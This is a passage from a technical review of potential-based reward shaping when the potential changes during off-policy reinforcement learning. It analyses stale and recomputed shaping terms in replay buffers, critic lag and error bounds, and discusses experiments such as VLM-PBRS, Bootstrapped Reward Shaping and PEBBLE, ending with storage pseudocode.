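Both potentials are calculated together from the same group of attempts. If an asynchronous version included some attempts by an older policy, the averages would reflect a mixture of policies and might be less useful. But each situation would still have only one potential in the calculation, whether the agent was entering or leaving it.

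## Does recomputing both terms under the current potential solve the problem?

After each revision of the potential, full recomputation replaces every stored shaping term with γΦ_k(s′) − Φ_k(s), where Φ_k is the latest version. The buffer then holds no stale or half-refreshed rewards, and rewards for different actions can't come from different versions. However, the critic still holds values it learned under the previous version.

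### The same optimal policies with shifting values

After recomputation, all the shaping rewards in the buffer use the same fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies and the correct values are Q(s,a) − Φ_k(s). The next revision of the potential produces another fixed-potential task with the same optimal policies, but the correct value of every action in s falls by Δ(s). Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of distinct fixed-potential problems and treats the learner's progress through them as an open optimisation question.

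If the potential eventually stops changing, a tabular Q-learner that recomputes both terms will reach the right policy under the usual conditions, because Q-learning then converges from whatever values the table held at the last revision. This convergence isn't guaranteed if the buffer keeps stale rewards. Full recomputation therefore removes the permanent error, but a temporary error remains after each revision.

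### How the critic lags behind

The literature on changing potentials mentions the moving target but does not derive the size of this error, so a derivation follows. Before a revision, the critic's prediction error on a stored transition is

r + γΦ_old(s′) − Φ_old(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

where Q is the critic's current estimate. Recomputing the reward changes only the two potentials, so the error gains

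γΔ(s′) − Δ(s).

The reward for a step that ends the episode changes by only −Δ(s). If the critic had learned the old values perfectly, all its estimates in s are now too high by Δ(s). The ranking of actions is still correct at first, because the excess is the same for every action. The ranking can become wrong while the critic catches up, because some estimates fall faster than others.

In the one-state example, suppose the potential of s rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The critic's values are 0.8 for finishing, 0.7 for waiting and 0.6 for cutting short, and the new correct values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Finishing and cutting short, the two exits, each have an error of −0.3. Waiting has an error of only 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03, because its target includes the critic's own estimate for s, which is also too high. The value of waiting can't fall far until the value of finishing has fallen.

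Even perfectly balanced training can then reverse the order. If the learner updates all three actions once per round with a learning rate of 0.1, waiting scores higher than finishing from round 7 to round 13, by at most about 0.005. A rise of less than about 0.29 would not have reversed the order.

Uneven training has a larger effect. Suppose the learner updates the value of cutting short once for every ten updates to the value of finishing, because the buffer holds fewer records of cutting short. Cutting short then scores higher than finishing from the 14th update of finishing to the 39th, even though all the stored rewards are correct. The correct order returns as the learner keeps drawing the same records, without any new exploration.

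A target network, the lagging copy that supplies next-state values, prolongs the error. Suppose the program periodically copies the current network into the target network, and the learner trains to convergence between copies.

| Time after the rise from 0.2 to 0.5 | Finish | Wait | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the revision | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| End of first interval | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| End of second interval | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
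| End of third interval | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| End of fourth interval | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Waiting looks best at the end of the first two intervals because the target network still values s under the old potential. In effect, each step that doesn't end the episode gets a temporary bonus of γΔ(s′). After a rise in the potential, this favours prolonging the episode, as refreshing only the arrival terms does, but here the bonus fades. After a fall, the bonus becomes a penalty. In the two-state example, a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 makes preparing first look worth 0.70 during the first interval instead of its correct value of 0.88, so finishing at once, at 0.80, wrongly looks better.

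### Removing the lag also removes the guidance

The program has both versions of the potential, so it could correct the critic directly by subtracting Δ(s) from every value in s, including those in the target network. The estimate for s′ then falls by Δ(s′) and the estimate for s by Δ(s), which exactly cancels the change in the reward. Every prediction error is the same as before the revision, and the critic no longer lags behind the potential.

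Unfortunately, the new potential no longer has any effect on learning. To see why, add the current potential back to the critic and call the result

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ_k(s).

This is the critic's implied estimate of the original, unshaped value. With both potential terms current, an update changes U by

α[r + γ max U(s′,a′) − U(s,a)],

which is ordinary Q-learning without shaping. The potential has dropped out of the formula, and it can affect the learner only when it changes. A revision leaves the critic's numbers alone and replaces Φ_old with Φ_new, so U jumps by Δ(s) for every action in s. If the program also subtracts Δ(s) from the critic, U doesn't change at all, and the agent learns exactly as it would have without the revision. Subtracting half of Δ(s) would halve both the lag and the guidance.

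With full recomputation, a tabular learner behaves like an unshaped learner that adds Δ(s) to its table entries for each state s whenever the potential is revised. This extends Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping with a fixed potential and setting the learner's initial values.

The same jump can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the new potential is a better guide than what the critic has already learned. This is more likely early in training than late. Before the agent has ever reached the goal, its estimates contain little information, and raising them along a promising route directs exploration there. Once the estimates are accurate, the jump only introduces errors that the learner has to correct.

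### What each way of storing the rewards gives up

Bahrpeyma separates three properties that are often conflated in discussions of replay. Valid pairing means that the departure and arrival potentials match, as Devlin and Kudenko's theorem requires. A faithful record means that each stored transition keeps the shaping reward the agent received. A stable target means that the critic's target values don't drift for reasons unrelated to its own errors. Bahrpeyma compares four options and finds that none secures all three properties without a drawback.

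| Option | Valid pairing | Faithful record | Stable target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store both original potentials | Yes | Yes | No | Each batch mixes many versions |
| Recompute both terms | Does not apply, as each version is a fixed-potential task | No | No | The original rewards are lost and the target shifts at each revision |
| Revise only between training periods, then flush or reweight the buffer | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Less reuse of old data |
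| Limit how fast the potential changes | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | An error remains, though it has a known bound |

If the program doesn't store the paired potentials exactly, limiting how fast the potential changes keeps the mismatch small but does not make the pairing valid. With exact storage, the pairing holds at any rate of change. The third option also requires that the potential stay fixed across all critic updates within a period, that target networks refresh in step with the periods, and that multi-step returns not cross from one period into the next. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the four options.

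Neither of the first two options in the table has a stable target, but they differ in where the learner ends up once the potential stops changing. With the original potentials, each action's value reflects the average of its stored versions, so the learner can settle on the wrong policy even though every record is faithful and validly paired. With full recomputation, the same data lead to the right policy. For a learner that samples single transitions, where the target settles matters more than whether the buffer preserves history. A program that needs the history for debugging can store it separately.

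Flushing the buffer removes the old rewards but leaves the old critic, so the prediction errors on new data still gain the term γΔ(s′) − Δ(s). The critic lags in the same way under full recomputation with the potential frozen between revisions, but that method keeps all the experience. Flushing is mainly attractive when evaluating the potential again for the whole buffer would take too much computation.

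Algorithms that train only on fresh data from the current policy don't have to choose how to store shaping rewards. According to Bahrpeyma, the reward still changes over time, and value estimates can lag behind a potential that changes quickly.

### VLM-PBRS: recomputing every 4,000 steps

Müller and Kudenko used full recomputation in VLM-PBRS, their method for learning a potential from a vision language model. After 10,000 steps of initial exploration, and every 4,000 steps from then on, the program shows the vision language model 20 random pairs of camera images and a one-sentence goal, such as "Open a drawer." It uses the model's choices to continue training the network that scores images and supplies the potential. It then recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer.

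The buffer holds 200,000 transitions, or 50 labelling cycles of data. Without recomputation, a full buffer could contain rewards from about 50 versions of the potential. A run of a million steps goes through nearly 250 revisions.

The tests used two simulated robot arms. In Meta-World, the arm had to open a door, a window or a drawer, or press a button. In Franka Kitchen, it had to open a microwave, flip a light switch or turn a burner knob, with other objects in view. The task reward was 1 on each step when the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. All agents learned with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer.

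Müller and Kudenko compared their method with three alternatives: the task reward alone, a dense reward that people designed using information hidden from the agent, and RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that also learns from a vision language model's preferences. RL-VLM-F uses the learned score directly as a reward, so it lacks policy invariance. To make the comparison fair, Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to RL-VLM-F's learned reward.

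Across five runs per setting, agents learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the task reward alone on all five main tasks. In the two main Meta-World tasks, all VLM-PBRS runs approached the optimal policy within the first 200,000 steps. Progress on the kitchen tasks was slower and less reliable. VLM-PBRS also beat the human-designed reward on the button task. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks.

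These results were achieved even though the language models were often wrong. Always choosing the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The models were right 59% of the time on the button, 55% on the window and between 60% and 75% in the kitchen. On the drawer and the door they were right just under 49.5% of the time, and on those two tasks VLM-PBRS did only slightly better than the task reward alone.

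In another test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the language model with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned faster when the labels were more accurate, and the benefit was clear from 60% accuracy upward. When every label was wrong, the potential encouraged the agents to avoid the goal. These agents tended to do worse than unshaped agents at first, but they still learned the task and later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the agents explore more.

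This is good evidence that a bad potential need not ruin the final policy, but weaker evidence about a *changing* potential. Labels that are always wrong are still consistent, so the potential probably settled into roughly the reverse of a good one, and the 1999 theorem already covers a fixed bad potential. Müller and Kudenko do not report how far each revision moved the potential, and none of the experiments turned recomputation off or tried another storage option. The results therefore show that a learner can do well with full recomputation, but not how much the recomputation contributed. The agents with the task reward alone and with the human-designed reward also had buffers five times as large, so only the comparison with RL-VLM-F keeps buffer size equal.

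The published settings give some idea of how long the critic's lag might last. At every second update, the target network moved 0.5% of the way towards the current network in Meta-World and 0.1% in Franka Kitchen. If the learner made one update per environment step, almost none of the old target network remained after 4,000 steps in Meta-World, but about 14% remained in Franka Kitchen when the next revision arrived. Müller and Kudenko attribute the slower learning in Franka Kitchen to its larger state and action spaces, and the experiments can't show whether the lag also contributed. They say that frequent changes in the shaped rewards may hinder convergence, and they propose agents that account for them as future work.

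### Does the theorem they cite apply?

Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem for their guarantee, but Bahrpeyma objects that it would not apply to the procedure even if the program recomputed both terms. Recomputing both would amount to fixed-potential shaping, repeated with a new potential each time, and the theorem concerns a different construction.

The published formula suggests that the program refreshes both terms, but the algorithm leaves out some details. The program evaluates the potential only for the state the agent has just entered, so it presumably reuses the previous step's value for the departure term. This is safe while the potential stays fixed, but at a revision, one transition might combine an old departure term with a new arrival term, as the 2012 theorem allows. This shouldn't happen in Meta-World, because episodes last 500 steps and the revisions fall between them.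 Kitchen episodes last 280 steps, so most revisions interrupt one. Even then, the mixed pair would affect one transition in 4,000 and disappear at the next recomputation.

A more serious gap is that the only reward in the records is the shaped one. Recomputing it requires the original task reward and, because the potential takes images as input, the camera images for both states. The algorithm stores images in a separate collection but does not show how it matches them to transitions, and the paper links to no code that would show this.

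Bahrpeyma is right that the citation does not fit the procedure. If the program recomputes both terms, however, the 1999 theorem ensures that no revision changes which policies are optimal. The argument still lacks a proof that the learner finds one of those policies while the revisions continue, and applying the 2012 theorem correctly would not have provided one.

### Bootstrapped Reward Shaping: a new potential at every update

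VLM-PBRS draws its potential from an outside source and revises it occasionally. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* goes to the other extreme. Its potential is the agent's own value estimate times a constant,

Φ(s) = η max Q(s,a),

so the potential changes whenever the estimate does. The program computes the shaping term just before it computes each target, which amounts to full recomputation at every update. If V(s) is the highest current Q-value in s, the target becomes

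r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′).

The paper proves that this process converges for a table of values if η is above −1 and below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The proof shows that each full update multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. This factor is below 1 in the stated range, so repeated updates bring any table to the same final values. The range includes only small positive values of η, with an upper limit of about 0.053 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 when γ = 0.99.

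At the limit, the critic's value for each state is V₀(s)/(1 + η), where V₀ is the true optimal value in the original task. The potential is η times that, or ηV₀(s)/(1 + η). (The theorem as printed omits the factor η, but the last line of the proof includes it.) The final action values are

Q₀(s,a) − ηV₀(s)/(1 + η),

so every action in a state shifts by the same amount and the order is correct. In the one-state example with η = 0.05, finishing, waiting and cutting short end up at about 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75.

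The same algebra holds for larger η, so if the values settle, they settle in the right order. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they settle when η is outside the proven range. The limit on η is a worst case, which an agent that alternates between two states can reach. In a seven-by-seven grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit is 0.11, learning kept getting faster as η increased to about three times that, and took roughly 20% fewer updates than without shaping.

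The Atari experiments used scales much further outside the proven range. They covered 40 games with γ = 0.99 and tried η at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with five runs of ten million steps for each game and setting. The baseline was DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. A scale of about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit, gave the best overall results. Larger scales performed worse, and negative scales did worse than a scale of 10. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, while shaping had a negative effect in 6.

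The counts for individual games probably overstate the benefit. For each game, the researchers reported the best of the six non-zero scales, whereas the baseline had only one setting. With five runs each, the best of six averages will often beat a single average by luck. The result for a scale of 2 across all games is more convincing because it does not depend on picking the best scale for each game.

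### Why such large scales can work

A potential made from the critic's own values contains no information that the critic lacks, so it isn't obvious why it should help. The implied estimate U partly explains why, at least for a tabular critic. Suppose η is 2 and an update raises the value of the best action in a state by 0.1. The state's potential then rises by 0.2, so the implied value of the best action rises by 0.3, and the implied values of the other actions in that state rise by 0.2 even though they weren't updated. If the update instead changes the value of an action that isn't the best and doesn't become the best, the potential stays the same and only that action's implied value changes.

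The effect resembles a higher learning rate. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* proves a version of this for learners that estimate only state values: shaping with scale η gives the same updates as an unshaped learner with its learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and its rewards divided by 1 + η. This probably explains why learning need not diverge at large scales. The convergence proof covers updates that replace each value completely, but a network update moves values only a small step, and tripling that step, as η = 2 would, may be safe.

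It also makes the Atari results harder to interpret. All the agents had the same nominal learning rate, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of shaping from that of larger effective steps. According to the paper, learners of action values, such as DQN, behave in a more complicated way. One difference is that, in the limit with η = 2, state values shrink to a third of their original size while the gaps between actions stay the same. Those gaps may be easier for a network to learn when the values around them are smaller, but the experiments did not test this.

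The paper also proves that no fixed potential produces the same series of updates, even though the final values match those of shaping with a fixed potential of ηV₀/(1 + η).

Both potential terms come from the current network, but the ordinary estimate of the next state's value comes from the target network. The target network is an older version, so the critic's lag is present at every update while the values keep changing. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues published the code for these experiments in *ShapedRL*, so other researchers can check this pairing of networks directly, which they cannot do with the VLM-PBRS paper.

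Bahrpeyma suggests computing such potentials from the target network and revising them less often than the critic, but notes that neither is an established solution. The Atari results are evidence against using the target network, since computing the potential from the current network worked far better. A potential that changes more slowly gives the critic a steadier target but older guidance.

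## How much drift changes the learned policy, and what have experiments shown?

Full recomputation takes time and makes the critic lag, so it is useful to know how much drift a learner can tolerate without it. A small mismatch between versions of the potential may still leave the best action ranked highest. The size of mismatch that is safe depends mainly on its type and the discount factor.

### A bound on the loss

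Suppose the average stored reward for every transition is within δ of r + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), which is valid shaping under some single potential Ψ. A policy then picks up an error of at most δ at each step, and discounting limits the total to

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

The learner looks for the policy with the highest return in the buffer's task. At worst, the errors lower the return of the truly best policy by δ/(1 − γ) and raise the return of a worse one by the same amount. The learned policy therefore gives up at most

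2δ/(1 − γ)

of the return in the original task. The same reasoning covers single decisions. Each Q-value is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best action in a state is safe if its lead over every other action exceeds 2δ/(1 − γ). This is a standard argument about small errors in rewards, but the papers on changing potentials do not apply it to mixed versions.

The bound is 20δ at γ = 0.9 and 200δ at γ = 0.99. In an undiscounted task with episodes of at most H steps, it is 2Hδ. The bound assumes that the learner solves the buffer's task exactly, so a neural network's errors add to the bound. Because δ refers to the average stored reward, random differences that average to zero do not affect δ.

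Bahrpeyma puts a theory of the rate of change first on a list of open problems, because no formal result in the review establishes how fast a potential may change. The bound is a partial answer, since it limits how bad the final policy can be but not how long the learner takes to reach it.

### From drift to reward error

Let D be the maximum of |Δ(s)|, the largest change in any state's potential between the old version and the new one. If the learner refreshes only the arrival terms, each reward is off by Δ(s), so δ is at most D. If it refreshes only the departure terms, the error is γΔ(s′), so the bound is slightly smaller, at γD. A fully stale reward differs from the current shaping by Δ(s) − γΔ(s′), which can reach (1 + γ)D in magnitude if the revision raised one state's potential and lowered the other's.

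With γ = 0.9, the loss is then at most 20D for one-term recomputation and 38D for stale shaped rewards. Stale rewards are not almost twice as harmful, even though their bound is almost twice as large.

The bound for stale rewards can be halved to 19D. Any potential can serve as the reference Ψ, and choosing the one halfway between the old and new versions puts both within D/2 of it. Stale rewards also do no damage if every transition has the same mix of versions, whereas the one-term error remains.

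The bound for one-term recomputation is also tighter if the revision raised some potentials and lowered none. All paths from a given state share the error at that state, so only errors at later states affect how policies compare. Those errors lie between 0 and D, so they can shift one policy's return relative to another's by at most γD/(1 − γ), which is 9D at γ = 0.9. The one-state example reaches this limit.

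### Thresholds in the example

The table gives the drift at which the learner starts to prefer the wrong action in the worked examples, where finishing earns a reward of 1. The third row uses the two-state task in which preparing first is the better plan.

| Mismatch | Wrong choice | Drift must exceed | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only arrival terms fresh, potential rises | Wait forever | (1 − γ)/γ | 0.111 | 0.0101 |
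| Only departure terms fresh, potential falls | Wait forever | (1 − γ)/γ | 0.111 | 0.0101 |
| Only departure terms fresh, potential rises | Finish without preparing | (1.2γ − 1)/γ | 0.089 | 0.190 |
| Stale rewards, finishing from the higher version, the rest from the lower | Cut short | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stale rewards, both exits from the higher version, waiting from the lower | Wait forever | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

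The threshold for endless waiting is low when γ is close to 1 because delay barely reduces the discounted reward. At γ = 0.99, putting off a reward of 1 by one step lowers its value by only 0.01, so a bonus of about 0.01 per step is enough to make the agent wait. At the threshold for γ = 0.9, the agent gives up its whole reward of 1, which equals the tighter bound of 9D.

A higher γ makes the two-state task less fragile, though it can make other tasks more so. The second state's larger reward becomes more valuable, so preparing has a bigger lead and it takes more drift to change the learned policy.

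The thresholds for stale rewards do not depend on γ. Cutting short ends the episode, so the agent collects that error only once. Waiting could add an error at every step, but both potentials in a stale waiting record come from the same version and describe the same state. The discounted shaping rewards for waiting forever therefore sum to the negative of that state's potential, whatever γ is.

Stale rewards do more harm when the agent can move back and forth between two states, X and Y. Suppose a revision raises the potential of X by D and lowers that of Y by D. Suppose also that all records of moving from X to Y date from before the revision, and all records of moving back date from after it. Each arrival then adds D more than the next departure subtracts, so the agent can collect a bonus of D at every step, as it can with one-term recomputation.

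These thresholds scale with the task reward, so they would be ten times as large if finishing earned 10 instead of 1. In VLM-PBRS, a drift of 0.0101 would be about 1% of the potential's range.

Even very slow drift can exceed such a threshold if the records are old. Suppose a program stores departure terms, recomputes arrival terms, and adds one record per update to a buffer of a million records. The average record is then 500,000 updates old. At γ = 0.99, steady upward drift of about 0.02 per million updates would be enough to make waiting look best in the one-state example.

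### When the bias fades and when it lasts

The bias disappears if the potential settles, new records replace the old ones, and the agent keeps trying every action.

Suppose a program refreshes only the arrival terms of its old records, and a potential rises by 0.2 and then stops changing. New records contain matching terms, so if half the records are old, the average bonus is 0.1. If the records of all actions turn over at the same pace, finishing looks best again once new records make up 44% of the buffer at γ = 0.9, or 95% at γ = 0.99. With a million-record buffer and one new record per step, reaching 95% takes about 950,000 steps after the last revision.

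With stale rewards, the learned policy can recover sooner. In the wrong-exit example, the correct ranking returns once about a third of the records of cutting short are new.

Removing an old record from the buffer does not correct the estimate that the learner formed from it. If the agent stops trying an action, the buffer eventually contains no records of it. If the values are stored in a table, the action's value then stays where the last update left it. A neural network may still change the value as it learns about similar actions, but not necessarily in the right direction. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes the same effect with exploration bonuses, where a bonus for reaching a new area remains in the Q-values after the area has become familiar.

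If the potential keeps changing, new records go out of date as fast as the learner discards old ones. So if the potential rises steadily and the learner recomputes only one term of the shaping reward, the average bonus never shrinks. The bias also lasts if the learner never discards the old records, as with protected demonstrations and offline datasets, or if some actors always hold older versions of the potential than others.

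### Recomputing learned rewards

The main experiment on recomputing stored rewards comes from *PEBBLE*, which trained agents without giving them the task reward. A scripted teacher with access to that reward compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. *PEBBLE* trained a reward model on the teacher's preferences, and the agent learned from the model's rewards using soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm that VLM-PBRS also uses. Earlier work on learning from preferences had mostly avoided outdated rewards by training only on fresh data, which needs far more experience.

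To measure how much recomputation contributed, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using 1,400 comparisons from the teacher and ten runs per setting. They added recomputation and an initial phase of free exploration one at a time. According to the paper, recomputation "significantly improves performance", and adding the exploration phase improved it further. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, and only for this task.

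The case for recomputing potentials is weaker than this result suggests. *PEBBLE*'s reward model supplies the whole reward, not a difference of potentials. An early version may reward the wrong behaviour, so it can mislead the learner even if every action has the same mix of versions. An early version of a potential would not change the final policy in that case. Recomputation in *PEBBLE* both made the buffer consistent and replaced poor rewards with better ones, and the experiment does not separate these two benefits. It also does not test one-term recomputation, because the model's rewards have no departure and arrival terms.

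*PEBBLE*'s main results are more encouraging about the critic's lag. With 1,400 comparisons, the full method performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the task reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. It also did so in six robot-arm tasks. The critic had to adjust each time the program replaced all the stored rewards, but the agents still reached the same final performance.

Recomputation has since become common in this line of work. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the way to reuse old data while a learned reward changes, and names the heavy computation it requires as the main limitation. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets preferences from a language model and recomputes all stored rewards after every update to the reward model, so that the whole buffer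 uses the same version.

### Storing exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses can also be either stored or recomputed. A common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. A record from the first visit contains a bonus of 1, but after 100 visits the current bonus is only 0.1. Potentials can drift in either direction, but exploration bonuses normally shrink, so stored bonuses tend to be too high and draw the agent back to states it already knows.

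Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents exploring a 40-by-40 grid with no task reward. An agent that stored its bonuses covered the grid much faster than one that moved at random, but more slowly than a "fast adaptation" agent, which computed each bonus when it needed it for an update. The fast adaptation agent also used a higher learning rate and made more updates per step, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from recomputing the bonuses.

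The researchers then tested their full method, DEEP, on four simulated control tasks with eight runs each. Adding stored bonuses to soft actor-critic made it much worse on two tasks and no better on the other two. In harder versions of these tasks, with sparse rewards and fewer helpful starting positions, stored bonuses helped on two and hurt on two. DEEP never did worse than soft actor-critic alone and learned much faster on the harder versions.

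Again, recomputation was not the only difference, because DEEP also trains one policy on the task reward and another on the bonus. The bonus therefore cannot distort the policy that the researchers evaluate, whereas a single policy trained on the sum would pursue the bonus even if every stored bonus were current. Whitney and colleagues also tried separate value functions with a single policy, and this variant never beat the method with stored bonuses, which suggests that the separate policies account for much of DEEP's advantage.

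Other systems have done well with stored bonuses. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) estimate how often an agent has visited a state. They assign random coin flips to each visit and train a network to predict the average flip, which tends to get closer to zero as visits increase. The program stores each bonus when it collects the transition, even though the network that produces the bonuses changes at every step. The method still outperformed earlier ones on most of nine difficult exploration tasks, including the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. We don't know whether recomputing the bonuses would have worked better.

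The bound doesn't explain this success. A stale bonus adds an error on each visit to a state, much as a stale departure term does. For a drift of 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 180, but an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't have a return above 100. The bound describes the worst case, and learners can do well even when the drift is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

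Recomputation does not remove the difficulty that comes from the changing reward itself. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gave the agent the information that determines its bonus, such as the visit counts, as an additional input, so that the bonus follows a fixed rule from the agent's point of view. This improved the performance of several kinds of bonus and worked better than earlier methods for stabilising them. For a changing potential, the equivalent would be to give the critic the version number, or whatever else determines the current potential.

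### Learned advice as a changing potential

The reward models and bonuses in these experiments are not potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues did learn true potentials from an adviser's rewards, and the potentials changed throughout training.

The researchers first tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid, where the adviser rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal. Agents that received these rewards directly got worse over time, because they found a loop that kept yielding reward. Agents that received the same advice as a changing potential learned much faster than agents with no advice.

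The second test was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers ran each method 50 times for 100 episodes and tuned the discount factor separately for each method. In the last tenth of training, agents with the learned potential balanced the pole for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,860 for agents with a fixed potential based on the pole's angle and 5,115 for agents with no shaping. When all three methods used a discount factor of 0.8, the averages were 8,662 with the learned potential, 3,745 with the fixed potential and 5,115 with no shaping.

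Both tests used good advice, so they couldn't reveal the error in the paper's claim that a potential starting at zero leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper also shows that once the learned potential settles, the shaping reward equals the adviser's own reward on average. This should have raised doubts about the claim, because an arbitrary extra reward can change the best policy, so some advice can mislead an agent that simply picks the action with the highest shaped value.

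In their four-cell grid, Behboudian and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.3 and an adviser that gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. With these settings, an agent next to the goal gets a return of 1 by stepping into it. If it steps away, comes back and then steps into the goal, it gets 0.3² = 0.09 from the task and 1 from the adviser, for a total of 1.09. The agent therefore prefers the detour, which explains why more exploration did not help.

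Behboudian and colleagues also repeated the two original tests and confirmed that good advice speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma cites their 2020 paper and a 2022 follow-up as a documented correction of the original claim. According to the review, the episode shows that a false claim of invariance can go uncorrected while other researchers adopt the method.

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative biases the choice of actions, so there are no reward versions to mix, but the designer still has to decide how long the advice should last. In the four-cell grid, they let the advice's influence fade over 5 episodes when the advice was bad and 50 when it was good, which requires knowing its quality in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also criticizes fixed schedules, which can waste effort on bad advice and drop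 good advice too early.

Changing *state* potentials have the same offset for every action, so the refuted claim is not evidence that they are unsafe. The agents also learned from each transition only once, without a replay buffer, so they never trained on stale records. The more relevant finding is that a mismatch between versions of a true potential slowed the corrected agents, even with good advice, but did not change their final policy.

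### No controlled comparison of storage policies

None of these experiments tests a true potential under different ways of storing the shaping rewards.

| Experiment | What changed during training | True potential? | Replay buffer? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | The whole reward | No | Yes | Whether consistency or better rewards produced the gain |
| Whitney and colleagues | A novelty bonus | No | Yes | How much recomputation contributed |
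| Lobel and colleagues | A novelty bonus | No | Yes | How recomputed bonuses would have done |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Learned advice | Yes, over state-action pairs | No | What replay would have changed |
| Behboudian and colleagues | Learned advice | Yes, over state-action pairs | No | What replay would have changed |

VLM-PBRS and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* do combine a changing state potential with a replay buffer, but their experiments always used full recomputation.

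Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of the trade-offs between storage policies, but could have missed one, having followed citations from a few founding papers up to August 2026 without systematically searching databases. No such study appears to have been published between then and early December 2026.

The tests that Bahrpeyma recommends for work on changing rewards include a comparison with the best fixed potential, a run in which the potential stops changing, and a run with deliberately misleading guidance. These would show whether revising the potential helps, but would not by themselves compare storage policies. To do that, an experiment would have to give the same learner the same series of potentials and vary only how the program stores or refreshes the shaping terms.

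The thresholds are a reason to vary the discount factor and the size of the revisions as well. In the one-state example at γ = 0.99, a drift of 0.05 is five times the limit for one-term recomputation but only a quarter of the drift needed for stale rewards to favour the worse exit. An experiment with only small revisions could therefore make stale rewards look harmless, even though they do damage when the potential changes more.

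## How can a training system avoid the error or detect it?

Almost every fault described so far depends on an old potential value that remains in use, usually in a stored reward or a cached term. The safest design therefore stores no potential values. The buffer keeps the task reward and the inputs from which the learner computes the shaping term when needed.

### What to store

```
when an actor takes a step:
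    buffer.add(s, a, task_reward, s_next,
               x, x_next,            # inputs to the potential
               ended, timed_out,
               version = phi.version)

when the learner trains:
    phi       = frozen copy of the latest potential
    batch     = buffer.sample()
    p, p_next = phi(batch.x, batch.x_next)    # one call, one version
    v_next    = target_critic(batch.s_next)
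    p_next, v_next = 0 where batch.ended
    target = task_reward + gamma * p_next - p + gamma * v_next
```

The program stores the task reward separately because it can't recover that reward from the shaped one once the old potential is gone. It also stores x and x_next, the inputs to the potential, which may differ from the policy's inputs. In VLM-PBRS these are camera images, and 200,000 colour images of 84 by 84 pixels need about 4.2 GB of memory. If training revises only the last layers of the potential network, the program can store the output of the unchanged layers instead of the images. For an agent with relabelled goals, the program has to write the new goal into both inputs before it evaluates the potential.

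Computing both terms in one call to a frozen copy of the network prevents another process from replacing the weights between them. The network also has to be in evaluation mode, because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would otherwise give the same state a different potential on every call. The training loop in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm* likewise puts its policy in evaluation mode before it collects data.

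Mismatched array shapes can also cause trouble. If the network returns a column of 512 potentials and the task rewards are a flat list of 512, common array libraries will combine every potential with every reward into a 512-by-512 table. The Stable-Baselines3 (2026) documentation warns that such mistakes raise no error.

True endings and time limits need separate flags. At a true ending, both the arrival potential and the critic's estimate are zero. At a time limit the task could have continued, so many learners keep the critic's estimate for the next state. That estimate contains −Φ(s′), which only the arrival potential can cancel. In the one-state example with a potential of 5, a wait that runs into the time limit should have a shaping term of −0.5, but setting the arrival potential to zero would make it −5. Grześ's rule of a zero potential at time limits suits a learner that treats the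 cut-off as a real ending and so drops the critic's estimate too.

Automatic resets can also supply the wrong arrival state. In Stable-Baselines3, the environment resets as soon as an episode stops, so the observation it returns belongs to the next episode. The library replaces this with the true final observation before storing the record. A shaping wrapper that used the returned observation would compute the arrival potential from the next episode's starting state.

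The learner can also compute the shaping for multi-step returns without extra storage. If the shaping terms in an n-step window all use the same version of the potential Φ, they add up to γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t), so the learner needs only the first and last states, which Ape-X kept. If the actors sum only the task rewards and leave the shaping to the learner, a new potential can arrive in the middle of a window without causing an error.

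The version tag does not affect the reward. It records which potential was current when the actor took the step, which helps with debugging later. This design is a form of full recomputation, so the critic still lags after each revision.

### The cost of relabelling and of computing at sampling time

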